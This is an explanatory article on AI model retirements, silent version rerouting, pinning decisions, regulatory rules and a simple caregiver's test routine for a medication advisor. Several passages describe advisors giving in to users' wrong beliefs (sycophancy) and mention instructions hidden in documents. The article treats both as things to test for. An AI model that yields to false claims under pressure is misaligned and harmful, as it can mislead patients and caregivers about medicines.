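OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, although both appear to be generally available models. It gave no reason in the announcement. It is also retiring the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as part of this shutdown, and outside monitors had found no changes in that snapshot over several months.

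The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI recommended that GPT-5 users move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead, but the shutdown date was still December 11. A hospital that had promptly tested GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to repeat its tests on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic gives little more than its minimum notice. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30. For most current models, it also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire them, usually a year after release. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud may not get a retirement email from Anthropic, and Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates.

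Google's practice is the most awkward for users who pin a model version. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Gemini-3.7-flash was only eight weeks old, and Google had previously used gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable model to pin. The changelog has no earlier entry about either change, though customers may have been notified in other ways.

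Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the newest entries, which continue this pattern. In September, Google said its Gemini 2.5 models weren't deprecated and would remain available until further notice, but since December 1, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash. Requests for gemini-4-argon will go to gemini-4-carbon from December 15, two weeks after the announcement and about two months after Argon's release.

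Rerouting requests from an old model version to a new one keeps a customer's software running, which is useful for a shop's chatbot. For a hospital, an error message would be safer, because staff would know they had lost the version they tested. With rerouting, the advisor keeps answering under the old name, so staff may not notice the change.

The same name can also refer to different models across one company's services. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed gemini-3.5-flash and gemini-3.7-flash as supported on November 16, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began rerouting requests for both. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found an October retirement date for that model on one Google service and none on the other.

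People who use only the app have separate model retirement terms from developers. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 90 days' notice that it would retire o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, but left its service for developers unchanged.

### Whether to pin

Pinning a model version lets an institution choose when to switch. Its record of the model's past answers continues to apply until then, and it can compare the old and new versions before switching. If the switch goes badly, it can return to the old version.

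But a pinned model also keeps its faults. A counseling service that had pinned a GPT-4o snapshot to avoid surprises might have kept a model that handled delusions much worse than GPT-5 did. A pinned model's knowledge goes out of date, and it misses the training that developers give newer versions to resist known attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document that the model reads.

Old models may also receive less care from their providers. In May 2026, Anthropic warned on a web page that deprecated models were "likely to be less reliable" than active ones. It did not say there how much less reliable, and the warning was gone from the page by December.

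Waiting too long to update makes the eventual change bigger. A customer who stays on GPT-5 until its last day and then moves to GPT-6.1 Sol skips several releases at once, so the old model's track record is a weaker guide to the new one. The replacement may also belong to a different class, as when Google replaces gemini-2.5-pro with a model from its faster, cheaper Flash line.

For high-stakes advice, pinning is usually still the better choice, provided that the institution uses it to schedule updates rather than avoid them. It should test each major release when it appears, while there is plenty of time, and switch once a version passes. Pinning is a poor choice for an institution that will never test new releases, since it would keep the old version's faults and still have to switch in a hurry later. For casual use, the newest version is generally fine.

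### What to keep when the old model goes

Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can use it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then lose access to the model for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again someday, but a hospital can't count on regaining access.

Once the old version is gone, saved prompts and answers are the only way to compare it with the new one. They matter even more after a silent update, when a pharmacist may learn of the change only because the advisor starts behaving differently. If a patient was harmed in March, they also let the hospital show what the advisor said at the time.

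She should record the model, app, settings and date, and keep the complete reply, any documents the app supplied and the full prompt, including the system prompt if she can see it. Patient records need the same protection here as elsewhere, so the permanent test set should contain no names or other identifying details.

Saved answers can't help with a concern that arises later. If the pharmacist begins to worry about sycophancy in 2027, she can't test how a model retired in 2026 responded to pressure. She should therefore run her broadest set of questions shortly before the old version is retired. Anyone who uses an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

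Users should also keep a copy of the collection outside the provider's platform. OpenAI's Evals service stored and ran tests. OpenAI made existing tests read-only on October 31, 2026, and scheduled both Evals and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on November 30. A customer who had kept everything there could have lost both the test and the model.

### What regulators require

Regulated fields dealt with changing models before chatbots arrived. Their rules apply mostly to companies that sell a product for a particular purpose, or to the institutions that use it, and much less to companies that make general-purpose models.

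The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A significant change to it can require a new application, which is a poor fit for software that improves every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can instead describe its planned changes in advance. The plan must explain how the company will develop, test and release the changes, and it must assess their likely effects. As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains, the FDA authorizes these changes as part of the original application. The manufacturer can then make them without applying again each time.

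This plan is similar to the pharmacist's procedure, except that a regulator reviews the rules before the test. It covers a general-purpose model only if someone has built the model into a medical device, so it does not protect a pharmacist who types a question into ordinary ChatGPT. When a device does include such a model, the device's manufacturer is responsible. If the model's provider swapped the model unexpectedly, the change would probably fall outside the plan, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to pin the model version or run its own copy.

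Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a provider must assess whether a "high-risk" system, such as one for emergency patient triage, meets the act's requirements before selling it. The provider must assess the system again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

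The provider must also monitor the system's performance throughout its life. A hospital that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor how it works, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Most of these duties were originally due to apply under the act from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A hospital should therefore check the current date before relying on these duties.

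The act applies directly to makers of general-purpose models, but their duties are lighter. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. They don't have to ask those companies before an update or keep the old version available. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a triage tool could itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties above. AI that a law firm uses for its own research mostly falls outside the high-risk list, which covers AI that helps courts, but not lawyers, interpret the law.

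The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for American banks, is the guidance that best describes the problem of a bought model. The Fed issued it jointly with two other regulators on April 17 to replace guidance from 2011. It recommends that banks validate models they buy from vendors and keep checking that they are accurate and fit for purpose, even if the vendor won't reveal the code or data. However, a footnote excludes generative AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a vendor's credit-scoring model but not an advisor built on GPT-6.

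The guidance is also not binding. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations for how banks manage risk. The regulators have said they will ask for public comments on banks' use of such models, but they had not yet done so in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) by the consulting firm CRA.

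### A routine for one person

Someone who looks after an elderly mother's medicines has no technicians and no snapshot to pin. She can still run a useful test in about 20 minutes:

1. Save 12 questions whose answers she has confirmed with a pharmacist or a reliable reference. One should lack a fact that the advisor would need, such as how much warfarin her mother should take tonight, with no recent blood test.
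2. Ask four of them with a wrong belief attached, for example "I'm fairly sure grapefruit juice is fine with simvastatin." It isn't.
3. Put each question in a new chat with memory off, and save the full answers with the date and the model's name.
4. Repeat this after every announced update, and every month or so in case of silent ones. If an answer has become wrong, ask again three times in new chats before blaming the update.
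5. Whatever the results, check any answer that could cause serious harm with a source that doesn't depend on the model.

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* similarly suggests that users compare models side by side on the conversations that matter most to them before the old one is retired. It also recommends turning on memory so that a new model can learn their preferences. That may help with everyday use, but she should still turn memory off for the test.

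A 12-question test catches only large changes. If an update made the advisor wrong on one in ten questions like hers, it would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time, and if it were wrong on one in 20, it would do so 54% of the time. False alarms are common too. An unchanged advisor that gets each question right 95% of the time will get at least one of the 12 wrong in 46% of runs.

The four questions with wrong beliefs are even weaker evidence. At the rates in the pharmacist's pressure test, the old version would give in on at least one of four questions 38% of the time, and the new version 86% of the time. Giving in once is therefore a reason to try a few more questions, and four firm answers don't prove that the advisor won't give in to her later.

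The test will also miss a decline in a subject she didn't include, or one that appears only after a long conversation. Twelve right answers are a good reason to keep using the advisor for everyday questions, but she should still call the pharmacist before changing her mother's dose.
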